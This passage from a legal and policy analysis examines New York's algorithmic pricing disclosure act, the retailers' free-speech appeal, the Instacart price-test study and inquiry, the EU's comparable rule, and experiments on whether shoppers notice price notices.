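The retailers' best precedent on this point was the Supreme Court's 2018 decision in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*). California had required licensed pregnancy centers that opposed abortion to tell women about state-funded services, including abortion. The centers had to advertise a procedure they didn't offer and were trying to talk women out of, whereas a retailer that posts New York's notice is describing its own prices. Rakoff relied on this difference, and it seems to be the right one.

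The interest Rakoff accepted was informing shoppers of the terms on which sellers offer products, including the price. The retailers called this "consumer curiosity", a phrase from a 1996 case in which the Second Circuit ruled against Vermont's labels for milk from cows treated with a growth hormone. The court found that consumers' interest alone couldn't justify the labels when the treatment had no discernible effect on the milk. Rakoff replied that an algorithm that sets the price affects what the shopper is offered.

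He went further and said the notice reduces deception because it helps shoppers understand that other people may see a different price. That is a lot to infer from eleven words that don't mention anyone else. A shopper might guess that prices differ, but she might also think the algorithm used her data to find the nearest store and showed her the same price as everyone else there.

Rakoff dealt briefly with the burden on sellers. He found it implausible that one sentence would fill much of a product page, and said that web pages by their nature have more room than printed advertisements. This is true of most pages on a laptop, but on a phone, where a search result may show only a small picture, a name and a price, the notice could be longer than the rest of the seller's text.

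The judge dismissed the complaint "with prejudice", which means that the retailers can't file an improved version. He gave no separate reason for this. On appeal, the retailers say that judges usually allow at least one amendment, and that they could add dictionary definitions and consumer surveys. The state replies that no amendment would help, and that the retailers never asked to amend even though the state had expressly requested dismissal with prejudice in its motion.

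### The appeal

The retailers appealed to the Second Circuit on 31 October 2025 (No. 25-2818). They did not appeal the denial of a preliminary injunction, a court order that would have blocked enforcement while the case continued. The Act therefore remains in force during the appeal.

In its brief of 6 January 2026, the National Retail Federation argues that Rakoff chose the test too early, chose the wrong one, and should at least have allowed a new complaint. It relies heavily on *Cornelio v. Connecticut*, where the Second Circuit said in 2022 that courts should rarely, if ever, dismiss this kind of free-speech claim before hearing evidence. In its brief of 10 February, the state answers that the choice of test is usually a question of law, and lists earlier cases where courts applied Zauderer on a motion to dismiss. Those cases seem to defeat any general rule that a judge must wait for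 evidence, but they don't settle whether New York's notice misleads people, which may depend on facts.

The retailers also say that Zauderer covers only disclosures that prevent deception. The state replies that the Second Circuit has applied the test more widely, including to rules meant only to inform buyers, and that five other federal appeals courts agree. The retailers will probably lose this point in the Second Circuit, but the Supreme Court would be freer to accept their argument.

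The retailers argue that a fact can carry a message, and they give the example of an imaginary law that makes farmers label produce as "not harvested by American labor". Even if true, the label would suggest that something was wrong with the workers. The example is a good one because the choice of which fact to print can express disapproval. But governments also require businesses to state facts for less suspicious reasons. In 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld country-of-origin labels on meat. It is harder to explain why a notice about pricing is more like the imaginary label than the real one. New York's notice is about data that affects what the buyer pays, so the state has an obvious reason for choosing this fact.

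Several groups that aren't parties to the case filed *amicus curiae*, or "friend of the court", briefs. The *Brief of Amicus Curiae Chamber of Commerce of the United States* asks the Second Circuit to reverse Rakoff's ruling. The Washington Legal Foundation, which often litigates for business interests, also supports the retailers. Its *National Retail Federation v. James* (2026) argues that Rakoff used the wrong test and that New York failed to show any public harm. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which campaigns for stronger privacy laws, urged the court to uphold the Act, according to MediaPost's *Watchdog To Court*.

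The Second Circuit had not set a date for oral argument when the state filed its brief, according to MediaPost's *New York AG Urges Court To Uphold Algorithmic Pricing Law*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's page about the case lists the appeal as pending. No argument or decision appears to have been publicly reported as of 5 December 2026.

### Can a true sentence mislead?

The retailers' best argument comes from the Zauderer case. The lawyer's promise about fees was literally true, but it misled readers who didn't know that lawyers distinguish "fees" from "costs". The Supreme Court considered the risk of deception self-evident, so it didn't ask for a survey. The retailers say that a true sentence written by the state can also mislead, and that they should have a chance to prove it.

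Suppose a bookstore offers fans of political thrillers a $40 bundle for $30, and a survey finds that six in ten shoppers who saw the notice beside the $30 price thought the store had raised the price for them. The notice would be true, but what it leaves out would have misled most of those shoppers. Checking the dictionary definitions of its words wouldn't reveal this.

The state has a good answer for this store, which can add "You save $10". Explaining which data a store used is harder. To reassure customers, a store may have to say that it used their past purchases and nothing about their income or health, which takes more room than the notice. The retailers can fairly complain that they would be using their own space to correct an impression the state created.

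Rakoff's narrower reading still has some merit. If a required disclosure failed whenever some people drew the wrong conclusion from it, few would survive. A diner might see a low calorie count and wrongly conclude that the meal is healthy. It is reasonable to expect a challenger to identify the false belief and show that the notice causes it in a substantial share of readers.

The retailers identified two such beliefs, that the seller used sensitive data and that it raised the price, but had no evidence of how many shoppers would hold them. The state calls the surveys they now propose hypothetical, and adds that "isolated instances of consumer confusion" couldn't change the outcome. But if a survey found that most shoppers misread the notice, the confusion wouldn't be isolated. Researchers have run experiments on how shoppers respond to price notices, so judges don't have to guess. The retailers'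 most realistic route to a win looks like an order letting them amend their complaint, though they made that harder to get by not asking Rakoff for it.

### How much evidence of harm the state needs

Whether there is enough evidence of harm depends on what counts as the harm. The retailers want evidence that sellers use personal data to overcharge people or discriminate against them, and there is little of it. Rakoff accepted a different harm, that shoppers don't know when a seller has used their data to set a price. This is almost obvious, since a shopper can't tell from a price how the seller arrived at it.

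Both sides rely on another part of *NIFLA*. California had required unlicensed pregnancy centers to tell women that the centers had no medical license. The Supreme Court struck the rule down, saying that even under *Zauderer* a disclosure must address a harm that is more than "purely hypothetical". The retailers take this to mean that a state needs evidence of injury. They point out that Justice Stephen Breyer complained in dissent that the majority was applying a searching standard.

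The details of the case favor New York. The Court faulted California for having nothing to suggest that women didn't already know the centers were unlicensed. It was therefore asking whether people lacked the information, and didn't demand proof that anyone had been injured as a result. Rakoff asked much the same question about shoppers. He cited no data for his answer, but he had the retailers' statement that they use algorithms to offer promotions to some customers and not others.

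The parties also disagree about the burden of proof. The retailers say the state must justify the notice, while the state says challengers must disprove every conceivable reason for it. The state relies on a 2010 decision in which the Second Circuit said that a state needn't provide "evidence or empirical data". That decision predates *NIFLA*, so the retailers can argue that the Supreme Court has since raised the standard. The Second Circuit has left open whether *Zauderer* requires somewhat more than the most lenient form of review, but it still applied the test generously when it upheld the workplace notice in 2025.

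The state's strongest argument is that the notice gives people relevant information they don't have. If that is its purpose, New York doesn't have to prove that personalized pricing is bad for them. The argument is weaker where personal data hardly affects the price, as in a random price test that uses a shopper's account number only to keep her price the same. If the Act requires a notice there, she learns very little from it about why she is paying that price.

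The state would have a harder time under intermediate scrutiny, but it says it would still win because a government may rely on studies, anecdotes and common sense. The retailers answer that New York could enforce its existing laws against discrimination and price gouging, or require a notice only when a seller uses certain kinds of data to raise a price. The state can fairly respond to the second suggestion that shoppers may care about their privacy even when they get a discount, and that, as with Instacart's eggs, it isn't always clear which price is the increase. It would be harder for the state to show that the notice reduces overcharging, since the notice doesn't tell a shopper whether she is being overcharged.

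### The food-delivery ruling

On 5 August 2026 the Second Circuit ruled against New York City in a case that looks similar because it also involves compelled speech and customers' data. DoorDash, Grubhub and Uber Eats had sued over a 2021 city law that required food-delivery platforms to give restaurants, on request, the full name, phone number, email address, delivery address and order contents of every customer who had ordered from them. The court held that the law violated the First Amendment as applied to the platforms' main ordering services.

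The city had argued that the Zauderer test applied because the platforms sell restaurants access to customers, which would make data about customers information about the service. The judges disagreed, reasoning that a customer's phone number is a fact about the customer. Information about the service would include the commission a restaurant pays or how the platform ranks restaurants. The court also noted that commercial disclosures are usually meant to help the recipient make a better-informed decision about the transaction, but the restaurants wanted the data for marketing.

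New York's pricing notice differs on both counts. The seller tells the person deciding whether to pay how it set its own price, and the notice doesn't require it to share her data with anyone. The court's example of how a platform ranks restaurants even helps the state, since it suggests that a business's methods can count as information about its service. The judges also described the lamp labels and calorie counts as proper uses of Zauderer, which weakens the retailers' claim that the test covers only deceptive advertising.

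The next part of the ruling helps the retailers more. The court applied intermediate scrutiny and found that the city had not justified presuming that customers agreed to share their data, or making those who objected opt out again with every order. The city could have asked customers to opt in, or let them opt out once for all orders. It said that restaurants' need for the data was self-evident, but the judges wanted evidence that these milder rules wouldn't work. If New York had to defend its notice under the same test, its own appeal to common sense might not be enough.

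Judge Michael Park agreed with the ruling but wrote separately that helping restaurants compete with delivery platforms isn't a substantial government interest. He contrasted that goal with the long history of disclosures that prevent deception or protect health and safety. The state can describe its notice as consumer protection, which the city couldn't do. But the court didn't need to decide whether the customer data was "purely factual and uncontroversial", so the ruling doesn't resolve the retailers' main objection to the notice.

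## The first year of enforcement and the Instacart inquiry

The retailers' appeal hasn't suspended the Act, so Attorney General Letitia James has been able to enforce it since 10 November 2025. The only publicly known inquiry under the Act concerns Instacart's price tests. Instacart says it assigned the prices at random, and it isn't clear whether the Act requires a notice beside a random price.

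### The consumer alert

James issued a consumer alert on 5 November, five days before the Act took effect. She asked New Yorkers to report sellers who left out the notice through a complaint form on her office's website. According to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) and the newspaper Newsday, she suggested that shoppers compare the price they saw online with the price other people saw, compare discounts on a website or in an app, and watch for a price that changed after they had shopped for the product online. Insurance Journal (2025) adds that personalized pricing is most common in sellers' apps and loyalty programs.

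The checks can show that prices differ, but not why. Matching prices don't prove much either, because software that puts two neighbors in the same group will quote them the same price. Firmer evidence requires people to look at the same product in the same store at the same moment, as volunteers had done with Instacart two months earlier.

### The Instacart study

*Same Cart Different Price*, published in December 2025, describes five tests that the think tank Groundwork Collaborative ran in September with Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products, and More Perfect Union, a nonprofit news organization. In 2022, Instacart had bought Eversight, whose software runs price tests. Instacart told retailers that the software could raise a store's sales by 1 to 3 percent and that "End shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment."

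The researchers emailed Consumer Reports members who had taken part in its earlier research projects, and recruited others through social media and More Perfect Union. Four of the tests took place over video calls, one each for a Safeway in Seattle, a Safeway in Washington, D.C., and Target stores in Saint Paul, Minnesota, and North Canton, Ohio. For the fifth, volunteers sat together in a conference room about a mile from another Washington Safeway.

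In each test, everyone selected the same store and added the same 18 to 20 items to a cart. They took screenshots of the prices, answered a survey about themselves, and left without buying anything. In the Safeway tests, they chose pickup so that delivery wouldn't affect the price. The researchers could use results from only 193 of the 437 people who sent in prices, and 14 of those 193 had been in the conference room. Many of the others had sent incomplete screenshots or picked the wrong package size or store.

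About 74 percent of the items had more than one price, and some, like the eggs in the state's court brief, had five. Among the items that varied, the highest price was on average 13 percent above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23 percent. Cart totals varied less, by about 7 percent on average, because a shopper could see a high price for peanut butter and a low one for crackers. At the Seattle Safeway, the same groceries came to $114.34, $119.85 or $123.93.

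The researchers also estimated that this could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year. That is 7 percent of $17,424, the household's yearly grocery spending based on the figure of $363 a month per person on Instacart's website. The estimate is too high for a typical household because 7 percent is roughly the gap between the highest and lowest totals. A family would lose $1,200 only if it bought all its groceries through Instacart, always saw the highest total, and would otherwise have paid the lowest. In North Canton, the shares of shoppers at each total imply that the average shopper saw a total about 2 percent above the lowest, which is roughly $350 a year at the same level of spending.

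Even the $350 figure depends on the assumption that everyone would have paid the lowest price without the test. At the Seattle Safeway, 62 percent of shoppers saw a box of Wheat Thins for $4.89, the highest of four prices. Instacart told the researchers that most customers see the "standard price". If $4.89 was the standard price, the test gave the other 38 percent a discount and raised the price for nobody.

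### What the study can't show

Everyone in the tests looked at the same store at the same time, so a sale, a shortage or a rush of orders can't explain why their prices differed. The shopper's location can't fully explain the differences either, since prices also varied among the volunteers in the conference room.

That leaves open how the software assigned prices to shoppers. The researchers compared prices by age, race, gender, income and, for the Target stores, how often people had used Instacart. The differences were small and not statistically significant. This fits Instacart's statement that it assigned customers to price groups at random and used no personal or demographic data, but it doesn't prove it. The five tests included 193 people, only about 40 per store, so the researchers could have missed a modest effect. They also didn't compare prices by device, browsing or detailed purchase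 history, which a seller might well use. Some volunteers had opened Instacart accounts just for the test, so the software had no past orders from them.

Groundwork Collaborative points out that Instacart has advertised the ability to use age, household income and purchase history in its experiments. This shows that the tools could use such data, but not that they did so in these tests. When Gardner and Gedye (2026) presented the study to a United Nations working group on consumer protection in *Same Cart Different Price*, they described it as asking whether Instacart charges different people different amounts. The study answers that question convincingly, but the Act requires a seller to give the notice only if data about those people was used to set the amounts.

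The Target results also raise the question of who set the prices. Instacart said that its retail partners set their own prices, but Target told the researchers that it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it copies Target's public prices and adds an amount to cover its costs, and that it had been testing how much to add. Instacart is the obvious company to hold responsible under the Act for those groceries. When a supermarket runs a test through Instacart, a court might have to decide whether the supermarket, Instacart or both must provide the notice.

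### The attorney general's letter

On 22 December 2025, Instacart said it was ending the tests, as Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025) reports. In its own statement, Instacart promised that two families shopping for the same items at the same store at the same time would see the same prices. It still denied that the tests had used personal data or shopping behavior. Retailers could still charge different prices at different stores, and Instacart would keep offering promotions and discounts, including those that food brands pay for.

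James wrote to Instacart on 8 January 2026. Insurance Journal's *New York AG Demands Instacart Hand Over Information About Price Tests* (2026) reports that she said the company may have violated the Act. She gave it until 29 January to hand over records of its price tests and of the screens on which it disclosed its use of data, according to Subscription Insider's *NY AG Demands Instacart Document "Price Experiments"*. She also asked about 14 named retailers and brands.

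Instacart had a notice, but Consumer Reports says James objected that shoppers had to go through fine print to find it. Instacart said it complied with the law. If a price needed the notice, James is right about the placement, because the Act requires the notice on or near the price and a shopper can fill a cart without opening a link.

The study gave James a reason to ask questions, but it can't establish a violation. None of the five stores was in New York, and all the tests took place in September, before the Act took effect on 10 November. In a November follow-up, 88 volunteers checked two products at 15 retailers and found similar differences at Albertsons, Costco, Kroger and Sprouts. This suggests that price tests were still common that month, but it isn't evidence about any particular store in New York. To show that the tests broke the Act, James would need records from between 10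 November and 22 December, when Instacart stopped testing.

Even with those records, she might not be able to penalize the company under the Act, because she can sue only over a violation that continues after a cease-and-desist letter. Her letter of 8 January only requested information, and Instacart had stopped the tests 17 days earlier. She may have more options under other laws. Fenwick's *Surveillance Pricing Under Scrutiny* notes that the state's other remedies remain available, and these include New York's general ban on deceptive business practices.

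One of the study's lesser-known findings fits that ban better than it fits the Act. Everyone who looked at Heinz ketchup at a Washington Safeway saw a sale price of $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price ranged from $5.29 to $5.59. The shoppers would all have paid the same price, so a notice about how Instacart set it would not have addressed the problem, which is that some saw a bigger discount than others.

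### Does a random price test use personal data?

Whether the Act covers a price test depends on how the software decides who sees which price. Suppose a grocer wants to learn whether eggs sell better at $4 or $5. It could run the test in several ways:

| How the software picks the price | What the price depends on | Is the notice required? |
|---|---|---|
| It makes a new random choice each time the page loads | Chance | No |
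| It charges $4 at some stores and $5 at others | The store | Probably not |
| It puts each account or device in a random group and keeps it there | Chance, tied to an identifier | Unclear |
| It offers $4 to people who haven't bought eggs lately | The shopper's behavior | Yes |

Picking a price at random each time a page loads is easy to defend legally but makes a poor test. A shopper who refreshed the page would see the price of eggs move between $4 and $5, and the grocer couldn't tell which price had persuaded her to buy. Sellers therefore usually want shoppers to keep seeing the price they saw first.

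A common way to do this is to run her account number through a formula that turns it into a digit from 0 to 9. The digit is unrelated to who she is, but it is the same every time. Shoppers whose digit is 0 to 4 see $4, and the rest see $5. The grocer could instead make one random choice on her first visit and save the result in her account. If a shopper isn't logged in, the grocer can use a cookie or a device number in place of the account.

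James could make a strong argument from the text that these tests need the notice. An account number identifies a specific consumer, so it is personal data. The software can't work out the shopper's price without it, and the Act makes no exception for data that reveals nothing about a person's habits or income. The same reasoning applies to a saved group, because the record "this customer is in the $5 group" is also linked to the shopper.

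The seller could answer that the account number works like a raffle ticket. If two shoppers swapped numbers, they would swap prices, although nothing about either of them had changed. It is hard to say that this grocer bases prices on shoppers' data, which is what Governor Hochul wanted sellers to reveal. A shopper who read the eleven-word notice would probably assume that the software had used facts about her to set the price. The retailers' claim that a true notice can mislead is most convincing here, and a judge might read "uses personal data" narrowly to avoid the constitutional problem.

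James has the better argument based on the law's text alone, but a case about a random price test would be awkward to bring while the retailers' appeal is pending.

The study suggests which method Instacart used. In Saint Paul, nearly all the shoppers fell into one of seven groups, and everyone in a group saw the same price for every item. Separate random choices for each product would almost never produce that pattern. Even with only ten products at two equally likely prices each, two shoppers would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching on all ten. Instacart says it assigned customers to groups by product category and location. To keep a shopper in her group while she fills a cart, the software has to recognize her somehow, if only for that visit. The volunteers recorded their prices only once, so the study can't show whether the groups carried over to their next order, but the records James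 requested might.

A partly random price test can also use past behavior. Suppose a brand offers a dollar off to a random half of the people who have stopped buying its cereal. Only people with that purchase history can get the discount. The grocer's software used that history to set the lower price, so the notice should appear beside that price.

Whether the grocer needs a notice also depends on how it uses the results. It can charge everyone the better price without one, but it needs one if it learns that people who order late at night don't mind paying $5 and charges only them that much. In 2024 Instacart's chief executive told investors that the company's tools help identify the product categories where customers are more sensitive to price, which sounds more like setting one price for everyone.

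Sellers can avoid this question by testing prices store by store, as supermarkets have long done. Instacart still lets retailers vary prices by store. Store-level tests are less precise because stores differ in many ways besides price, but they don't require data about the shopper.

### Promotions are the easier case

James may have a stronger case over Instacart's promotions than over its tests. Instacart told the researchers that brands using its advertising service "may use behavioral data" to decide on discounts and promotional offers. Groundwork Collaborative says Instacart's tools let retailers and brands target offers at new or existing customers, people who live near a competing store, or people with certain in-store shopping habits. A discount based on a New Yorker's shopping habits needs the notice for the same reason the bookstore's offer on political thrillers does.

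These promotions continued after the price tests ended, so James could still send a cease-and-desist letter about any that lack a proper notice. They may also explain why Instacart had a notice even though it denies using personal data in the tests.

### The public record so far

More than ten months after the 29 January deadline, James has not announced any findings about Instacart. Instacart's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the company's financial report for the quarter to 30 June, has a section on other litigation that lists pricing among many subjects of consumer claims but doesn't mention New York. The company says there that it doesn't expect these matters to have a material effect on its business. That omission is only weak evidence that James has dropped the inquiry, since even a penalty of $1 million would be small for a company that earned $111 million that quarter.

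Instacart's $60 million payment settled an FTC case, separate from the pricing inquiry, over its advertising of free delivery and its enrollment of customers in a paid membership, according to Consumer Reports.

House Oversight Democrats also wrote to Instacart's chief executive, Chris Rogers, about the claim that the company assigned prices at random. The House Oversight Committee's *Letter to Instacart* (2026), dated 5 March, cites the FTC staff's study of personalized pricing and research on how pricing software can lead competitors to collude, which is a separate concern. Several supermarkets used Eversight's software, but the volunteers compared the prices different shoppers saw in one store, so their results don't show whether rival stores coordinated their prices.

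The FTC's orders of October 2026 may produce more information about Instacart than the New York inquiry has. The FTC is asking how companies set prices in general, so its questions aren't limited to six weeks or one state. DoorDash, which received the same orders, plans to buy Instacart for about $17 billion. Law360's *Tech Prices, Driver Networks Hang Over DoorDash Tie-Up* reports that antitrust specialists expect regulators to examine the deal closely, partly because of the timing of the FTC's inquiry.

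No cease-and-desist letter, lawsuit or settlement under the Act appears to be public as of 5 December 2026. James may have acted privately, since the Act doesn't require her to publish her letters and a seller that fixes its displays by the deadline never has to appear in court. It is therefore impossible to tell from the public record whether the law is working well through private warnings or hardly working at all. *How State Actions Are Reshaping Surveillance Pricing Risk*, a Law360 article by lawyers at the firm Steptoe, refers to "heightened state enforcement activity", but it covers the states as a whole, and California has its own inquiry.

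It is just as hard to tell how many other sellers comply. They don't have to register or report their notices, so there is no official list of who displays the notice or where. Compiling one would require checking apps and product pages from within New York, ideally with several accounts, since a seller may have to show the notice to some customers but not others. Fenwick advises businesses to document the data their pricing software uses and to check every place where customers see a price, but such reviews are internal.

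## Europe's disclosure rule and experiments on price notices

New York's law saw too little public enforcement in its first year to show whether price notices help shoppers. The European Union has had a similar rule for longer, since 28 May 2022, and researchers have tested price notices in laboratories.

The European Union's disclosure rule comes from *Directive (EU) 2019/2161* (2019), which amended four consumer laws. A directive sets requirements that each member country must write into its own laws, which then bind sellers. This one expanded the list of facts that sellers must give shoppers before a purchase to include, where applicable, "that the price was personalised on the basis of automated decision-making".

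According to the directive's preamble, shoppers should be able to consider the risks of a personalized price when deciding whether to buy. In *The Calculus of Data Disclosure and Price Acceptance*, Tjon Akon points out that the preamble doesn't explain how they should assess those risks.

### The two rules compared

The duty now sits in the *Consumer Rights Directive (CRD)*, and it differs from the Act in most of its details.

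| | European Union | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Automated decision-making personalized the price | An algorithm set the price using the shopper's personal data |
| Sales covered | Online, by phone, and away from the seller's premises | Any, including in a shop |
| Wording | The seller's own | Eleven fixed words |
| Placement | Clear, and before the shopper is bound | On or near the price, at every display |
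| Main exclusions | Healthcare, gambling, passenger transport | Insurers, many financial firms, some subscriber discounts, fares based on distance and time |
| Penalties | National fines, which can reach at least 4 percent of turnover in some cross-border cases | Up to $1,000 per violation, after a warning letter |

The European rule looks narrower than New York's. Attorney General James can argue that the Act covers a grocer's random price test if the software relies on account numbers. Under the European rule, it is harder to argue that the grocer "personalised" a price it set at random, especially as the preamble refers to profiling shoppers to judge their purchasing power. Neither rule requires a notice for a price that changes only with demand.

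European sellers can also choose how to word the notice. A shop could write "We picked this price for you", which sounds like a favor. New York prevents this by requiring a fixed sentence, but that requirement is also the basis for the retailers' free-speech case.

Neither rule makes the seller explain much. European sellers don't have to disclose the criteria behind a personalized price, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington & Burling. *Making Personalised Prices Pro-Competitive and Pro-Consumers* (2020) discusses a right to know the impersonal price as well. A shopper who saw both prices would know whether personalization had raised or lowered hers. But a seller who personalizes every price may have no impersonal one, and could invent a high figure to make everybody's price look like a discount.

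The directive's text seems to allow a notice at the checkout. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2024)258* (2024) describes a duty to alert consumers "when presenting them with a price", which suggests an earlier moment. Even on that reading, unlike New York's law, the directive doesn't explicitly require the notice beside every display of the price.

The European rule excludes airline tickets, one of the products that shoppers most often suspect of personalized pricing. It is broader than New York's in finance, because a later amendment extended a similar duty, starting in June 2026, to financial services sold at a distance.

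The European fines can be much larger. When several countries act together against a widespread violation, the maximum fine must be at least 4 percent of the retailer's yearly sales in those countries. For a retailer with €500 million in such sales, the maximum would be at least €20 million.

### Europe's record so far

There appears to be no official count of how many European sellers comply with the rule. Before it existed, Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) argued in *Personalised Pricing* that the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, already required sellers to disclose the most controversial kinds of personalized pricing and to get shoppers' consent first. They found no sign that the industry had adopted either practice. Sellers may have been ignoring the law, or few of them may have been personalizing prices.

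The same ambiguity makes compliance with the newer rule hard to measure. As in New York, an inspector can count the notices on websites but can't tell from the prices alone whether any required notices are missing.

For a review of the EU's consumer directives, the research consultancy WIK-Consult interviewed companies and others and checked websites for compliance on personalized advertising and personalized pricing. The review called compliance on advertising "patchy" and concluded that the way companies followed the rules had not let consumers make truly informed choices. Sellers probably do no better on pricing, because personalized prices look like any other prices. Shoppers can often guess that an advertisement is aimed at them, for example when it shows shoes they looked at the day before.

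The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act*, proposed on 11 November 2026, draws on a 2024 review that found three consumer directives still relevant but identified gaps and legal uncertainty. The proposal would replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation, which binds sellers directly. It would apparently keep the price notice, which is part of the Consumer Rights Directive. The Commission has proposed separate changes to that directive and says they would cut paperwork while maintaining consumer protection.

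According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 13 would introduce a ban on personalized pricing based on profiling if it is reasonably likely to cause harm and the seller knows "with reasonable certainty" that the shopper is a minor or vulnerable. A games company with a date of birth on file showing that a player is a minor couldn't use her profile to set a price reasonably likely to harm her. Sellers wouldn't have to collect extra data to learn whether a shopper is protected, so a company that never asked her age might escape the ban. The rushed parent in the FTC staff's hypothetical probably wouldn't count as vulnerable, because the proposal's criteria are disability, age, credulity, or a misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair judgment.

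The Commission itself could fine companies up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover for some widespread violations. The European Parliament and the member governments have not yet taken positions, and the rules would apply only 12 months after the law entered into force. The European consumer organization BEUC had asked for more in its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which called on the EU to prevent pricing based on tracking or profiling for all shoppers, with some exceptions.

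### Do shoppers notice?

In court, New York suggested that a shopper who reads its notice could compare her price with someone else's or turn off tracking cookies. Researchers have tested versions of both.

The consumer policy committee of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, commissioned the best-known experiment on comparing prices. A team from Dublin's Economic and Social Research Institute ran the study in Dublin in October 2019 and repeated it in Santiago, Chile, in March 2020 (Julienne, Barjaková and colleagues, 2021, *Online disclosures fail to make consumers aware of personalised pricing*). In each city, a market research agency recruited a representative sample of 210 adults, who took part in person on laptops.

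Participants first did a task that revealed personal information relevant to their willingness to pay. They then shopped in a simulated online store, and some of the purchases were real. Two retailers sold equivalent items on separate browser tabs. One of them used "personalised pricing" on some items, so that its price was higher or lower than on the other tab. The researchers randomly divided the participants into three groups:

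- One group saw repeated notices on the personalized tab saying that the retailer had used their personal data to calculate the prices.
- Another saw the same notices with an added explanation that the prices might be higher or lower than other consumers'.
- The control group saw no notice.

Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they remembered a notice. Between 6 and 38 percent did in Dublin, and between 4 and 15 percent in Santiago, depending on the strength of the notice and how strictly the researchers defined remembering. So most people in Dublin didn't recall a sentence they had been shown several times. The notices had at most a negligible effect on whether participants realized, while shopping, that a retailer was personalizing its prices.

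The notices also did not change what people bought. When the personalized tab charged more, participants paid on average 2 percent more than the equivalent item cost on the other tab. Neither notice reduced that loss or helped people take advantage of the personalized discounts. The result on discounts matters because the personalized tab sometimes had the better price, so a fall in purchases from it would not have been a success in itself.

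Although most participants failed to notice personalized pricing on a page that disclosed it, they overwhelmingly rated the practice as unfair when a questionnaire described it, even if it gave the customer a discount. Two-thirds in Dublin and just over half in Santiago thought it should not be allowed online.

The study can't rule out a modest effect. Each group had about 70 people per city. If roughly half the people in two such groups answered yes to a question, the margin of error on the difference between them would be about 17 percentage points. The purchase results are probably more precise, since each person bought several things. OECD's *The effects of online disclosure about personalised pricing on consumers* says the experiment "cannot confirm a significant effect" on purchases. This weaker claim describes the result better than the flat statement by Julienne and colleagues that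 the notices had no effect.

No published experiment appears to have tested New York's exact eleven words. The first of the OECD notices is similar, since it also told shoppers that the price they saw was based on their personal data. The results are a problem for both sides in the retailers' lawsuit, because if few shoppers take in the notice, it can neither mislead nor inform many of them.

### When shoppers know which data counts

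Turning off cookies hides data, and people may be better at hiding data than at comparing prices. Bó, Chen and Hakimov (2023), in *Strategic Responses to Personalized Pricing and Demand for Privacy*, studied people who knew that a statistical model would use their behavior to set a product's price. Participants answered a survey about their personal characteristics, and many changed their answers to get a better price. They did this more successfully when the survey's topic was similar to the product's. When the topics were less similar, participants asked for less privacy and made worse choices about it.

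Shoppers can easily guess that saying they love chocolate might raise the price of a chocolate bar. It is harder to guess how their taste in films might affect that price, though a model may find a pattern linking the two. New York's notice doesn't specify which data the seller used, so it is least helpful when the link between the data and the price is least obvious.

Porat (2024), in *Bargaining with Algorithms*, tested whether people would turn down a good price now to get a better one later. Participants in an online experiment received $10 in each of up to four rounds and could use part of it to buy a $10 Walmart gift card. The card cost $7 in the first round. After each round, the price rose by $1 if the participant had bought the card and fell by $1 if she had declined. One participant in ten received a real payment, based on a randomly chosen round.

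A participant who valued the card at its full $10 had good reason to hold back. If she bought in all four rounds, she would pay $7, $8, $9 and $10, for a total gain of $6. If she declined the first offer and then bought three times, she would pay $6, $7 and $8 and gain $9. (Since only one round could pay out, her expected payment depended on the average rather than the total, but the ranking is the same.)

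Some participants did hold back from buying, even without a notice that explained the rule. The effect was larger and statistically stronger among those told explicitly that their decisions to buy could change later prices. Some people also passed up cards that cost less than the cards were worth to them. Two further groups could stop the algorithm from using their data, either by refusing its collection in advance or by deleting it afterwards. They tended to hide purchases, which would have raised the price, and to leave decisions not to buy on record, which lowered it.

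This is the best evidence that a notice can change behavior, but it doesn't transfer easily to New York. Even Porat's participants who didn't get the extra notice knew that an algorithm set the price and that it might differ between rounds and between people, which is much of what New York's sentence conveys. The extra notice identified which behavior mattered, unlike New York's. Participants could also see the price respond within minutes. The Act gives shoppers no right to delete their data or stop a seller from using it, whereas EU privacy law gives people a right to have their data erased in many cases.

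Even an effective notice may not make people better off overall. *Behavior-Based Price Discrimination and Data Protection in the Age of Algorithms* (Porat, 2026) models a market in which sellers learn from past purchases and shoppers can respond strategically. In the model, mandatory disclosure may reduce overall welfare, while rights to erase data or opt out of its collection could increase it.

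Disclosure could do harm if it leads shoppers to refuse purchases so that they look thrifty and get lower prices later. Suppose an item costs the seller $4, a shopper values it at $10, and the price is $8. If she buys it, she gains $2 and the seller gains $4. If she refuses, they lose that combined $6. A lower price next month would move money from the seller to her, but it wouldn't bring back the missed sale. It is unknown whether such losses are large in real shops, where most people can't put off buying essentials such as milk to influence later prices.

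### Effects on sellers and officials

A notice could also work without shoppers reading it, if sellers stopped personalizing prices so they wouldn't have to display it. They plausibly have a motive, since most people in Dutch surveys by Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius, as in the OECD study, considered personalized pricing unfair and favored a ban. PYMNTS's *Can Algorithmic Pricing Disclosures Build Consumer Trust?* speculates that some companies might brand themselves "algorithm-free" while others advertise that their algorithms save customers money.

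This is still conjecture, since no study appears to have measured how many sellers in Europe or New York gave up personalized pricing because of a notice. At least some seem to have kept it. Proskauer opened its March 2026 article on the Act by asking readers whether they had seen its eleven-word notice in their food-delivery apps. If most shoppers overlook the notice, as the OECD participants did, sellers lose little by posting it.

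Dropping the practice would not always help shoppers either. The Act covers discounts, so a seller's easiest way to avoid the label may be to stop offering them. That would hurt buyers like Ben who won't pay the single price.

Regulators and journalists may read the notices most closely. PYMNTS reports that Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when its staff published their study of pricing tools, called New York's rule an "absolutely vital" tool for regulators. Her claim has some merit, because a notice on a product page is a dated public admission that the seller uses personal data to set that price. A journalist can photograph it and ask what the data is, and an official can demand the records. A missing notice can also help officials, because the omission is itself a violation.

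There is no public example yet of a notice leading to an investigation. The Instacart inquiry grew out of the volunteers' price comparisons. Notices would also lead investigators mainly to sellers who obey the disclosure law.

### From the laboratory to the shop

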